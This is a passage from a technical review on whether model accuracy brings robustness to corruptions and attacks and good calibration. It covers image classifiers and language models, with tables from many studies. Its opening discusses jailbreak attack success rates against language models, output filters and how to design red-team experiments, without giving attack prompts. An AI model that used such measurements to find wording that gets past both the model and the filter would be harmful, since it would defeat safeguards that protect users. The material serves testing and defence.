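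Agents also remain open to attack. The Singapore Consensus cites 60,000 exploits, but that total leaves out failed attempts, so it does not give a success rate.

We can't tell from the low rates for frontier models whether capability is responsible. These models are far more capable than a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, but their developers have also worked much harder to make them refuse harmful requests. Many commercial systems add safeguards outside the model, such as filters on inputs and outputs.

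A filter lowers the success rate of attacks on the whole system even if the model stays the same. How much it helps depends on how often it misses attacks that get past the model. If 8% of attacks get past the model and the filter misses 10% of those, only 0.8% succeed. But if the wording that fools the model also tends to fool the filter, so that the filter misses half, 4% succeed. The filter is usually a classifier, so it has the weakness that Howe and colleagues measured. An attacker who knows about the filter will look for text that gets past both it and the model.

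Of the three possible causes, training aimed at robustness has the best evidence. Mądry and colleagues, Howe and colleagues, and the Tulu comparison all show large changes in resistance with no change in model size. Greater capability helps a model apply clear rules and handle variations on attacks it has trained against, but capability alone has given unreliable protection in every field researchers have studied closely.

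An experiment could separate the causes by giving models of several ability levels the same robustness training, in varying amounts including none. Testers would attack every version with and without the outside filters, adapting their attacks to each one. If ability itself makes models resistant, attacks should succeed less often on stronger models even without robustness training. If ability mainly makes the training more effective, the gap between weak and strong models should grow with the amount of training.

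Ehghaghi and colleagues show that one step of a gradient search can take many times as much computation as trying a template, so equal numbers of attempts would not make this a fair comparison. Testers should report attack success at several levels of computation and include attacks the developers did not train against. They should also check that the models still answer harmless requests.

The experiment would need more data than most current tests provide. Beyer and colleagues note that common collections contain 100 to 500 harmful requests. If 75 of 150 requests led to successful attacks, the true attack success rate could plausibly be between 42% and 58%. Testers would need about 1,050 independent requests for each model to have an 80% chance of telling a true rate of 5% from one of 8%.

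Small technical choices can affect an attack's measured success rate as much as the differences under study. Beyer and colleagues ran the same attack on the same Llama model and got success rates between 71% and 85%, depending on details such as the format of the conversation and the numerical precision. Leaving out the system message, the standing instructions that come before a conversation, lowered the rate to 47%. Outsiders can often test only the complete commercial system, so developers would have to run much of this experiment themselves or give testers access to the model without its filters.

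## Whether calibration follows from accuracy

Guo and colleagues found in 2017 that deep neural networks were more accurate than the neural networks of a decade earlier, but that their stated confidence was less reliable. This early result contradicted what one might expect, which is that a model that knows a subject better can also better judge which of its answers are right.

### Newer networks and temperature scaling

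The table compares LeNet-5, a design from 1998, with two much deeper designs from the mid-2010s on two collections of small photographs.

| Test | Network | Error | ECE | ECE after temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | LeNet-5 | 15.6% | 3.0% | 0.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-110 | 6.2% | 4.6% | 0.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | DenseNet-40 | 5.9% | 3.3% | 0.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | LeNet-5 | 44.9% | 4.9% | 2.0% |
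| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-110 | 27.8% | 16.5% | 1.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | DenseNet-40 | 26.5% | 10.4% | 1.2% |

On CIFAR-100, ResNet-110 made 17 fewer errors per hundred images than LeNet-5, but its expected calibration error (ECE) was more than three times as large because it was overconfident. Higher accuracy doesn't seem to cause worse calibration, since DenseNet-40 was both more accurate and better calibrated than ResNet-110.

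Guo and colleagues traced the problem to the way networks are trained. The usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the right label. Once a large network labels nearly all its training images correctly, it can still lower the loss by becoming more confident. Raising its confidence from 90% to 99% on a correctly labelled image cuts the loss from 0.105 to 0.010. The network makes more mistakes on new images, so the extra confidence is unjustified there. Late in the training of one 110-layer network, error on test images fell from 29% to 27% while the loss on those images rose.

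Temperature scaling corrects much of this after training. A classifier computes a raw score z for each label and turns the scores into probabilities. Temperature scaling divides every score by the same number T first:

confidence = largest over labels k of exp( zₖ / T ) / Σⱼ exp( zⱼ / T )

Temperature scaling divides a classifier's scores by a number T before converting them to probabilities. If the scores for three labels are 4, 1 and 0, the confidence in the top label is 94% with T = 1 and 74% with T = 2. The developer chooses the T that gives the lowest loss on labelled images kept out of training. Changing T doesn't change which label has the highest score, so accuracy stays the same.

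After this correction, ResNet-110 was better calibrated than LeNet-5 on both tests. Its overconfidence was mostly a uniform exaggeration, which could be removed by fitting one number in a fraction of a second. So calibration did not come with accuracy in these networks, but it could be added with very little computation, at least by anyone who had labelled examples from the conditions in which the network would be used.

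### Calibration after the inputs change

The weakness of temperature scaling is that it depends on those labelled examples. In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) fitted the temperature on ordinary images and then tested the networks on corrupted ones like those in ImageNet-C. They also tested ensembles, which average the probabilities from ten separately trained networks. The table gives the median ECE across the corrupted test sets and the level that the worst quarter exceeded.

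| Test | ECE | Ordinary network | With temperature scaling | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Median | 12.7% | 4.9% | 3.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | Worst quarter, above | 28.8% | 18.0% | 11.0% |
| ImageNet | Median | 10.2% | 7.2% | 3.2% |
| ImageNet | Worst quarter, above | 16.4% | 12.9% | 5.3% |

Temperature scaling still helped, but much less than on clean images. A temperature that suits clean images is too low once corruption reduces accuracy more than it reduces confidence. Ensembles probably did better because separately trained networks disagree more about unfamiliar images, which lowers their average confidence. Networks with twice as many filters were no better calibrated under medium or heavy corruption, so the ensembles' advantage did not come from size alone.

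Temperature scaling worsened calibration on ad-click data when Ovadia and colleagues replaced some of the input categories at random. The median expected calibration error (ECE) was 11.3% with temperature scaling and 9.7% without it. On handwritten digits, the method that was least accurate on ordinary images had the best Brier score once the digits were heavily rotated or shifted. Most of the digit classifiers were also highly confident on images from a different dataset, for which none of their labels could be right.

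### Image models that were accurate and well calibrated

Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, repeated the comparison with 180 image models from 16 families. Two of the newest families, Vision Transformers and MLP-Mixers, were highly accurate and well calibrated, even without temperature scaling. Neither uses convolutions, the small sliding filters that earlier image networks relied on.

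Within most model families, larger models were more accurate but slightly worse calibrated on ordinary images. On heavily corrupted images, the larger models were better calibrated. Accuracy and calibration also improved together on several natural distribution shifts, including drawings and sculptures of familiar objects. This is good evidence that pursuing accuracy can improve calibration in unfamiliar conditions, where temperature scaling is least reliable.

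But Minderer and colleagues also found that more training data can raise accuracy while barely changing calibration. They compared versions of one network first trained on 1.3 million, 12.8 million and 300 million images. After temperature scaling, the ECE of these versions was 1.85%, 1.82% and 1.85%. They suspect that a network's design matters more for calibration than its size or training data.

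Their study also shows that ECE can easily mislead in this dispute. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model has 100 answers in each bin. By chance, the share of right answers in a bin will differ from the average confidence. The typical gap is about 4 percentage points at 50% confidence and 2.4 points at 90%. If two models are perfectly calibrated, the more accurate one is also more confident, so it will tend to have a lower measured ECE. This bias grows as testers use more bins. For one family of networks, changing the number of bins reversed the relation between accuracy and ECE.

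### Where accuracy enters the scores

The Brier score mixes in accuracy more directly. Take all the answers to which a model gives the same confidence p, and let a be the share of them that are right. Each right answer contributes (1 − p)² and each wrong one p², so the average is

a(1 − p)² + (1 − a)p² = (p − a)² + a(1 − a)

With w for the share of all answers that have a given confidence, the whole score is

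Brier score = Σ w(p − a)² + Σ w · a(1 − a)

Ren and colleagues split the score into a calibration term and a refinement term. The refinement term would remain even if every stated confidence matched the true rate.

A model that is right 90% of the time and always states 90% has a calibration term of 0 and a refinement term of 0.9 × 0.1, so its Brier score is 0.090. A model that is right 99% of the time and always states 80% has a calibration term of 0.19², or 0.036, and a refinement term of 0.010, so its Brier score is 0.046. The second model's stated confidence is 19 points too low, yet its Brier score is about half that of the perfectly calibrated model, so a better Brier score does not imply better calibration.

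The refinement term splits again. If A is the model's overall accuracy, then

Σ w · a(1 − a) = A(1 − A) − Σ w(a − A)²

The term A(1 − A) depends only on accuracy. The sum subtracted from it, called resolution, reflects discrimination. It is large when answers given at high confidence are right much more often than those given at low confidence.

A model that always states the same confidence has a resolution of zero. For example, suppose two models are each right 90% of the time. The first always states 90% confidence. The second states 99% for four fifths of its answers and 54% for the rest, and its accuracy in each group matches the stated confidence. Both have an ECE of 0. The first model's discrimination score is 50%, no better than chance, because it gives right and wrong answers the same confidence. The second model's discrimination score is 90%, and its Brier score is 0.058, compared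 with 0.090 for the first.

ECE also changes with accuracy. If a model gives every answer 100% confidence, its ECE equals its error rate. Raising its accuracy from 80% to 95% would cut the ECE from 20% to 5%, but its confidence would be no better at separating right answers from wrong ones, and its discrimination score would stay at 50%. Discrimination has a different weakness, which is that it depends on the mix of questions. Mistakes are easy to predict on a test that combines very easy questions with nearly impossible ones.

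### Why language models become overconfident

A language model first learns to predict text, with a loss much like the one used for the image classifiers. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* argues that this stage should leave the model's probabilities roughly calibrated, because otherwise simply rescaling them would lower the loss. The model will still make mistakes. For example, if 20% of the birthdays in its training text appear only once, then according to the paper, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

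A model can become overconfident in later training, when developers teach it to write answers that people prefer. If people tend to prefer assured answers to hesitant ones, and can't always check which are correct, the model learns to sound assured. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) describes this training as rewarding confident responses whether or not they are right.

The usual exams also reward guessing, because most give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Suppose two models can each correctly answer 700 of 1,000 four-choice questions without guessing. One answers "I don't know" to the other 300 and scores 70%. The other guesses, gets 75 of the 300 right and scores 77.5%, with 225 more wrong answers. A developer who selects models by exam score will choose the one that guesses. If exams deducted three points for a wrong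 answer, guessing would raise a model's expected score only when it had more than a 75% chance of being right. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* recommends changing the scoring of the main benchmarks, since a few extra tests for made-up facts would not outweigh all the exams that reward guessing.

This argument explains guessing better than it explains overconfidence. A model could guess somebody's birthday, say it is 1% sure, and lose no marks. Exams scored this way don't reward a model for exaggerating its confidence or for stating it accurately.

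*CALIBER* (Finlay, Kurien and colleagues, 2026) shows what can happen when training ignores stated confidence. The researchers trained a 30-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems under several reward schemes. Some schemes rewarded only right answers, while others added a reward that falls with the squared difference between the stated confidence and a target, such as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. With that target, the average penalty is the Brier score, so the model does best by stating its true chance of being right. The table gives results on new problems of the same kind.

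| Training reward | Accuracy | ECE | Discrimination | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 75.1% | 13.7% | 60.9% | 0.144 |
| Right answers only | 83.3% | 16.2% | 52.8% | 0.166 |
| Right answers, and confidence stated before reasoning | 82.8% | 2.3% | 50.8% | 0.143 |
| Right answers, and confidence stated after answering | 82.6% | 2.9% | 80.7% | 0.110 |
| Right answers, and confidence stated at both points (CALIBER) | 81.7% | 2.2% | 79.7% | 0.115 |

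Rewarding only right answers raised accuracy by 8 points but left the model's confidence almost useless. The model's Brier score nearly equals its error rate of 16.7%, the score of a model that always claims certainty. The version that states its confidence before reasoning has an excellent ECE, but its confidence doesn't distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones. Its Brier score of 0.143 is almost exactly A(1 − A), the score of the constant forecaster described above.

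The four trained versions differ by less than two points in accuracy, so the differences in their confidence come from the training target rather than from accuracy. Improving calibration lowered accuracy slightly, and the improvement carried over only partly to different questions. On a test of obscure facts, where every version was right about 5% of the time, expected calibration error (ECE) was 94.2% for the version rewarded only for right answers and still 39.9% for CALIBER.

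### Models tested in 2026

Comparisons among commercial models are harder to interpret because the models differ in many ways. *Confidence Bench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) asked 15 models each of 200 unpublished four-choice questions three times and had them state their confidence in every answer. The questions covered spatial puzzles, exact arithmetic, the wording of well-known books, and facts that no model could look up, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a certain day.

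Someone who guesses at random and always states 25% would get a Brier score of 0.25 × 0.75, or 0.1875. Five of the 15 models scored higher, which is worse. A model with respectable accuracy can do this too, since one that is right 70% of the time and always certain scores 0.30. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had the worst score, 0.367, although it was newer than several models that beat it. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tied for the best, 0.103.

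ffrench-Constant and colleagues conclude that the most accurate model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview at 82.7%, was not the best calibrated. The tie makes this a weak example, and the Brier score does not isolate calibration anyway. Their human volunteer provides a better one. The volunteer, who had internet access and one minute per question, was right only 70.5% of the time but had a Brier score of 0.105. Subtracting each Brier score from A(1 − A) leaves resolution minus calibration error, which comes to about 0.10 for the volunteer and 0.04 for Gemini. The volunteer's confidence was therefore much more informative, although one person is not much of a sample.

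Larger models did better than smaller ones of the same generation. Reasoning also helped GPT-5, whose score improved from 0.141 at low effort to 0.117 at standard effort, then worsened slightly to 0.121 at high effort. Some of these gains may simply be gains in accuracy.

*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to holding accuracy fixed. In its LifeEval test, a model is given a person's sex and an age the person has already reached. It then guesses the age at death and estimates the chance that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. American life tables give the real chance for any guess, and the best possible guesses would be right 56.8% of the time on average.

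| Models | Accuracy | Mean confidence | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five reasoning models | 54.2% | 53.5% | 3.7% |
| Six chat models | 52.8% | 66.5% | 15.0% |

Both groups guessed almost as accurately as possible, but the chat models' ECE was four times that of the reasoning models. Individual models differed even more. GPT-4o matched the most accurate reasoning model at 54.5% and had an ECE of 8.5%, while Claude Haiku 3 was right 53.0% of the time and had an ECE of 26.7%. However, stating the right confidence here takes some calculation, so the reasoning models may be better at working out probabilities without being better at recognising their own mistakes. All these models date from 2025 or earlier.

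Across all their question sets, Michael and colleagues found that the models' confidence averaged 88% and their accuracy averaged 79%. The models were overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, as people are. When they had to guess someone's age at death to within a year, their average confidence was 34.2%, but they were right 9.6% of the time. This pattern of overconfidence and underconfidence occurs whenever confidence changes less than accuracy as questions get harder. A model can therefore look better calibrated merely because a test has become easier for it.

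Newer models still make confident mistakes. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, September 2026) audited six leading models on 41 questions about invented financial documents. In one condition the models received only the relevant documents, and in the other they had to find them in a larger folder. The table shows two of the six models.

| Model and documents | Overall accuracy | Answers stated at 90% or more | Mean confidence in those | Accuracy in those |
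|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, relevant only | 82.9% | 123 of 123 | 98.5% | 82.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, full folder | 78.9% | 118 of 123 | 98.4% | 81.4% |
| Fable 5, relevant only | 89.4% | 97 of 123 | 94.5% | 94.8% |
| Fable 5, full folder | 77.9% | 81 of 118 | 93.5% | 88.9% |

With the full folder, Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were about equally accurate, but Fable 5 was less overconfident. Grouping all their answers into Sánchez's four ranges of confidence gives an expected calibration error of about 10% for Fable 5 and 19% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Fable 5 more often had to answer after using up its search budget, which may have caused some of its caution.

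When the six models had the full folder, 72% of their wrong answers had a stated confidence of 80% or more. The automatic grader had marked some correct answers wrong because of their format, for example "$8.4M" instead of "$8.4 million", and a provisional rescoring lowered the share to about 50%. Even a well-calibrated model can produce shares this high. Suppose a model states 90% confidence for 950 answers and 50% for another 50, and is right at exactly those rates. It will make 95 mistakes at 90% and 25 at 50%, so 79% of its mistakes will be at 90% confidence. The table's comparison of confidence with accuracy is better evidence of overconfidence.

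Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, tested a model's forecasts about open problems in mathematics. In August 2026 they asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 conjectures in geometric analysis that it had at least a 50% chance of settling, with a probability for each. They removed 13 that were already solved or badly stated, then compared the remaining forecasts with what the model went on to achieve.

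| Stated chance | Conjectures | Mean stated chance | Share solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 52.5% | 4.8% |
| 60–69% | 19 | 62.1% | 5.3% |
| 70–79% | 17 | 72.4% | 17.6% |
| 80–89% | 8 | 82.5% | 37.5% |
| 90–99% | 1 | 90.0% | 0% |

The model settled nine of the 87, or 10.3%, which is a remarkable result for open conjectures but far below the 61.7% it had forecast on average. Its Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by forecasting 50% every time. Using the bands in the table, the calibration term accounts for about 0.27 of that score and the refinement term for about 0.08.

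The forecasts still gave some information about which conjectures would be solved. A solved conjecture had a higher forecast than an unsolved one in 71.4% of pairs, though with only nine solved conjectures, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 52% to 91%. Forecasts corrected band by band had a Brier score of 0.083, only modestly better than the 0.093 from forecasting 10.3% for every conjecture.

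Some of the overconfidence comes from the way the list was made. A forecaster whose errors average zero will still overrate some problems and underrate others. The overrated ones are more likely to pass a 50% cut, so the average forecast on the resulting list will be too high. This effect seems unlikely to explain a gap of 51 points, but a list chosen by somebody else would be a fairer test.

More capable models are sometimes less overconfident. *Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, 2026) found that a strong model overestimated its success on computer tasks by 13 points, compared with 22 and 38 points for two smaller models.

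### Comparing models at equal accuracy

Calibration does not strictly follow from accuracy, since temperature scaling and the reward schemes of Finlay and colleagues change calibration while barely affecting accuracy. It is still unclear whether calibration tends to improve as developers build more capable models. Most of the comparisons above can't settle this, because a more accurate model automatically gets a better Brier score, and a given test is easier for it.

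A better comparison would give each model questions hard enough that it answered about 70% of them correctly. If greater ability improves calibration, the more capable models should still have a smaller gap between confidence and accuracy. Testers would report that gap separately from discrimination, and say whether the confidence was too high or too low. Easy questions would also produce too few wrong answers to measure discrimination reliably, since a model that is 99% accurate makes only about ten mistakes in a thousand answers.

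To find out whether calibration comes from ability or deliberate training, developers would have to test models of several sizes before and after each stage of training, with and without a reward for accurate confidence. They should also fit a temperature for each version on ordinary questions, then test it on unfamiliar kinds of questions. If the more capable models stayed calibrated on the unfamiliar questions without the reward, separate work on calibration would matter much less. If they needed the reward, or if the temperature correction worked only on ordinary questions, developers could not expect to get calibration by pursuing accuracy.

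## Whether the three properties improve together

A model's errors on corrupted inputs, its errors under attack and its misplaced confidence might all come from the same weakness. If so, a developer could fix all three with one remedy, and a test for one would help predict the results of the others. If they are separate problems, a model can do well on one test and fail another.

### One training method for every property

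The best evidence that one method can improve all three properties comes from PixMix, which Hendrycks and colleagues presented in the 2021 paper that grouped five "safety measures". PixMix alters each training photograph by mixing it up to four times, each time with either an intricate picture, such as a fractal, or an altered copy of the photograph, and keeps the original label.

The table gives results on CIFAR-100. Every figure is a percentage, and lower is better. The attacker may change each colour value by up to 2 out of 255. The last column gives the RMS calibration error on corrupted images.

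| Training | Error on clean images | Error on corrupted images | Error under attack | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 21.3 | 50.0 | 96.5 | 31.2 |
| Mixup | 21.1 | 48.0 | 97.4 | 13.0 |
| CutMix | 20.3 | 51.5 | 97.0 | 29.3 |
| AugMix | 20.6 | 35.4 | 95.6 | 18.8 |
| PixMix | 20.3 | 30.5 | 92.9 | 8.1 |

PixMix improved every measure, so the three properties can improve together, but the gains differed widely. It cut errors on corrupted images by about two fifths and calibration error by three quarters. Under attack, the network still misclassified 93% of images, even though the attacker could alter them only a quarter as much as usual. On ImageNet, the same attack reduced every network tested to zero accuracy.

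Some of the gain in calibration follows directly from the gain in accuracy. If the ordinary network's confidence exceeded its accuracy by about 31 points on corrupted images, raising accuracy by 19.5 points without changing confidence would have cut the gap to about 12 points.

That can't explain the result for Mixup, which blends two photographs and their labels so that the network learns to give answers such as 70% dog and 30% ship. The network's calibration error fell by 18 points, but its error on corrupted images fell by only 2 and its error under attack rose slightly, so Mixup evidently changed its confidence much more than its answers. On ImageNet, Mixup lowered calibration error from 12.0% to 7.3% on corrupted photographs but raised it from 19.7% to 44.6% on paintings, toys and other renditions of familiar objects.

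*IPMix* (Huang, Bao and colleagues, 2023), which introduced a later method of the same kind, compared several ways of combining the same image alterations. Two of them gave nearly equal errors on clean images (18.3% and 18.2%) and on corrupted ones (28.1% and 27.4%), but their calibration errors were 3.8% and 13.5%. A detail in how the training images are mixed can therefore change calibration a lot while barely changing robustness to corruptions.

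### From random noise to nearby errors

The theoretical link between corruptions and attacks is stronger. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* that if a classifier makes mistakes in random noise, we should expect adversarial examples close to clean images.

Picture an image again as a point in a high-dimensional space, with a flat boundary between it and the region where the classifier errs. Add independent, normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ to every colour value. Only the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary can carry the image across. That part is a single normal variable with standard deviation σ, however many values the image has. If the classifier errs on a share μ of the noisy copies, the distance to the nearest error is therefore

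d = −σ · Φ⁻¹(μ)

where Φ⁻¹ is the probit function from Miller and colleagues' line. With noise of 0.1 per value, on a scale from 0 to 1, and an error rate of 1%, Φ⁻¹(0.01) is −2.33 and the nearest error is about 0.23 away.

The noise also moves the image in every other direction. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so a typical noise vector has a length of 0.1 × √150,528, or about 39. The nearest error is about 170 times closer to the original image than a typical noisy copy is. Random noise almost never points straight at that error, but an attacker can search for the right direction. The attacker's change, spread evenly over the image, would be about 0.15 per value on the usual 0 to 255 scale.

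The formula also suggests why resistance to attack improves so slowly. For the distance to the nearest error to double, the error rate in the same noise would have to fall from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 600,000.

Real boundaries are not flat, so Ford and colleagues checked the formula on several CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks. For each test image, they found the noise level that caused 1% errors, then used a gradient attack to search for the nearest error. For most images, the distance to that error was close to the formula's prediction. In one example, a network labelled 0.1% of the noisy copies of a panda photograph "miniature poodle". The formula predicted that the nearest poodle error was at a distance of 0.246, and an attack found one at 0.189. But an attack that could aim for any wrong label found an error at 0.024, so an estimate based on one kind of error can be far larger than the distance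 to the nearest error of any kind.

For images that already contain noise, a theorem relates the error rate to the distance to the nearest error without assuming a flat boundary. If the error rate in noise is μ, and μ is below one half, then at least half of the noisy images are within −σ · Φ⁻¹(μ) of an error. A classifier that often errs in noise therefore cannot resist attacks on noisy images. But a classifier that errs extremely rarely in noise may still be vulnerable, because its errors could be scattered so that one lies near every image.

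*When adversarial examples are excusable* (Kindermans and Staats, 2022) also found a link between noise and attacks, on an artificial task where the true boundary between the classes was known. Ordinary test errors were mostly near that boundary, on images that people also found harder, but adversarial errors occurred almost everywhere and were often obvious mistakes. Training with random noise removed most of the adversarial errors, and most of the rest were near the boundary.

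A noise test can also expose a false defence. Ford and colleagues tested several defences that only hid the gradient from attackers, and none improved accuracy in noise. But a real defence can fail the test too. In heavy noise, Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained digit-reading network classified 78.2% of digits correctly, compared with 96.9% for an ordinary network. The adversarially trained network had learned to resist small changes by applying a threshold to the pixels, which doesn't work when the noise is large.

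### Adversarial training helps with noise and hurts in fog

If corruptions and attacks were one problem, adversarial training should help with every corruption. Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues tested this on corrupted CIFAR-10 images in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (2019). Some results from their table are below.

| Images | Accuracy, ordinary training | Accuracy, adversarial training | Errors multiplied by |
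|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 96.3% | 87.3% | 3.4 |
| Glass blur | 56.8% | 80.2% | 0.46 |
| Speckle noise | 70.4% | 81.8% | 0.61 |
| JPEG compression | 80.1% | 85.4% | 0.73 |
| Low contrast | 82.3% | 77.0% | 1.3 |
| Brightness | 94.9% | 87.1% | 2.6 |
| Fog | 90.0% | 72.6% | 2.7 |
| Average of all 15 corruptions | 77.3% | 81.0% | 1.08 |

Average accuracy on corrupted images rose by almost 4 points, yet the mean corruption error (mCE) got worse, from 100% to 108%. The mCE divides the errors on each corruption by those of the ordinary network. That network made few mistakes in fog, so the adversarially trained network's extra mistakes there count heavily. A developer could truthfully report that adversarial training improved corruption robustness or that it reduced it, depending on the average chosen, and a carmaker could not learn from either average that the network had become worse in fog.

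Yin and colleagues explain the pattern by the scale of detail each corruption disturbs. Noise and blur mostly affect fine detail, whereas fog and low contrast mostly affect broad areas of light and dark. Adversarial training makes a network rely less on fine detail and more on the broad areas. When they added noise only at the coarsest scales, the ordinary network made less than half as many errors as the adversarially trained one. With noise at the finest scales, the adversarially trained network did much better.

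The explanation is incomplete, though. Yin and colleagues also trained a network on random noise that matched fog at every scale, which should have prepared it for fog. But its accuracy in the heaviest fog was 46.3%, compared with 74.3% for the ordinary network. AutoAugment, a varied mixture of image alterations, worked much better. It raised average accuracy on corrupted images to 86% and improved results on all but one corruption, even after Yin and colleagues removed its brightness and contrast changes.

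### Adversarial training and confidence

*Robust Models are less Over-Confident* (Grabinski, Gavrikov and colleagues, 2022) compared 71 adversarially trained networks with ordinary networks of the same designs. The adversarially trained networks were consistently less confident in their wrong answers, even on clean images.

Grabinski and colleagues' calibration figures are harder to interpret. On clean CIFAR-10 images, they report an average calibration error of 0.67 for the ordinary networks and 0.19 for the adversarially trained ones. Ordinary networks are right on about 95% of these images and are highly confident, so the average gap between their confidence and accuracy cannot be near 67 percentage points. The researchers define the error with an adjustable exponent, and a high exponent would give more weight to the largest gaps, which may explain the numbers. They also note that adversarially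 trained networks are not always better calibrated, especially on clean images.

Lower confidence is not necessarily more informative either. Confidence separated right answers from wrong ones about equally well in both groups of networks on clean images, common corruptions and an unfamiliar type of attack. The adversarially trained networks had a clear advantage only under gradient attacks like those used in their training.

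In the PixMix paper's ImageNet results, adversarial training raised RMS calibration error from 5.6% to 15.5% on clean images but lowered it from 12.0% to 10.2% on corrupted images and from 19.7% to 10.2% on renditions. The reason may be that adversarial training mainly makes a network less confident, which would improve calibration where the network was overconfident and worsen it where its confidence was about right.

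Poor calibration can also distort a test of adversarial robustness. If a network gives the right label a confidence of almost exactly 100%, the loss is practically flat, so a gradient attack has little gradient to use. Temperature scaling restores the gradient. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) reports that this correction greatly reduced the measured robustness of overconfident models. Testers should therefore correct a model's temperature before they attack it, or they may mistake extreme confidence for robustness.

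### All three measured on the same models

*Beyond Accuracy* (Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues, 2025) makes the broadest comparison, measuring nine properties of 326 ImageNet classifiers. It divides accuracy on corrupted images and accuracy under attack by clean accuracy, so that a model doesn't score as more robust just because it is more accurate overall. Across all 326 models, it found no statistically significant correlation between corruption robustness and adversarial robustness, or between either of these and calibration error.

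The overall result combines patterns that differ by architecture and training data. Convolutional networks that were more robust to corruptions tended to be less robust to attack, but this tendency disappeared among those trained on a larger collection of images. Transformers that were more robust to corruptions also tended to be more robust to attack.

Hesse and colleagues also compared matched groups of models that differed in one aspect of training. For the two kinds of robustness, higher is better. Their calibration error combines ECE with a per-class measure, so it is much smaller than an ordinary ECE.

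| Change in training | Corruption robustness | Adversarial robustness | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 0.66 to 0.62 | 0.12 to 0.52 | 0.0056 to 0.0068 |
| More images, convolutional networks | 0.67 to 0.71 | 0.14 to 0.15 | 0.0048 to 0.0026 |
| More images, Transformers | 0.69 to 0.75 | 0.21 to 0.17 | 0.0046 to 0.0027 |
| First learning from unlabelled images, then fine-tuning | 0.67 to 0.73 | 0.16 to 0.24 | 0.0034 to 0.0045 |

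Several of these differences could be due to chance, including the fall in corruption robustness after adversarial training, but no change clearly improved all three properties. More images improved corruption robustness and calibration but hardly affected resistance to attack, the same pattern as with PixMix. The rise in calibration error after adversarial training is weak evidence, but it conflicts with the usual reading of Grabinski and colleagues' results. Hesse and colleagues could reproduce most of the earlier findings that conflicted with theirs by testing sets of models similar to those in the earlier studies, so the disagreements probably come from which models researchers chose.

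There is less evidence on language models. *Beyond Hallucinations* (2025) found that two open models, from the Mistral and LLaMA-3 families, were about equally robust but differed substantially in calibration. Rabanser and colleagues found that larger agents were generally better calibrated and handled accidental faults better. But they did not test resistance to attack, the property that most often failed to improve with the others in image models.

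### What a combined score can hide

Corso and colleagues score a model from 0 to 1 on each of their five properties and average the scores into one number, which they call a holistic reliability score. This makes it easy to find methods that improve several properties at once. Using more training data, fine-tuning large pretrained models and combining several models all raised the score.

However, an average allows strength in one property to make up for failure in another. A model that scores 0.9 on four properties and 0 on adversarial robustness would be useless as a filter that people try to evade, yet it averages 0.72, the same as a model that scores 0.72 on all five.

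Hesse and colleagues' combined score, called QUBA, first expresses each property in standard deviations from the average model, so that properties with large numbers do not dominate:

QUBA = Σ w × (model's score − average score) / standard deviation, divided by Σ w

The sum runs over the nine properties, with the sign reversed for those where lower is better, and w is the weight of each property. By default, accuracy, calibration and model size each get the same weight, while three kinds of robustness share that weight between them. Adversarial robustness therefore makes up one eighteenth of the total. Being one standard deviation smaller raises a model's score as much as being three standard deviations more robust to attack.

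The models in second and third place show what this can do to a ranking.

| Property | Hiera-B-Plus (2nd) | ConvNeXtV2-B (3rd) |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 85% | 87% |
| Corruption robustness | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| Adversarial robustness | 0.24 | 0.28 |
| Calibration error | 0.0130 | 0.0023 |
| Balance between classes | 0.93 | 0.81 |
| Size in millions of parameters | 69 | 88 |
| QUBA score | 1.03 | 0.96 |

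ConvNeXtV2-B is more accurate than Hiera-B-Plus, more robust to both corruptions and attacks, and much better calibrated. Its combined score is lower mainly because its accuracy and confidence vary more from class to class and it is larger. Those may be good reasons to prefer Hiera-B-Plus, but readers can't tell from the combined scores alone that they determined the ranking.

Hesse and colleagues let users change the weights. They also show that rankings barely change when they calculate the averages and standard deviations from a random sample of 100 models. *Beyond Hallucinations* reports that the best and worst models in its combined ranking stay the same under several sets of weights. A model can rank high in a stable ranking and still be inadequate. The top model in the QUBA ranking scored 0.21 for adversarial robustness, well below the average of 0.52 for adversarially trained models.

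Averaging can also hide which tests are informative. *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness* (2025) compared models' resistance to attack with their similarity to human vision on many benchmarks. Average similarity was only weakly related to accuracy under attack, but scores on some individual benchmarks, especially those involving texture, were strongly related to it.

A developer can avoid the worst of these problems by setting a minimum for each property that the intended use requires, then using a combined score only to choose among the models that meet every minimum. For example, a minimum of 0.5 for adversarial robustness would rule out the top model in the QUBA ranking, regardless of its other scores.

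## Whether separate testing makes deployed systems safer

A robustness or calibration test makes a deployed system safer only if it reveals something that accuracy hasn't already shown and somebody acts on the result, for example by holding back a release or adding a human check. Systems that score better on the test also have to cause less harm in use.

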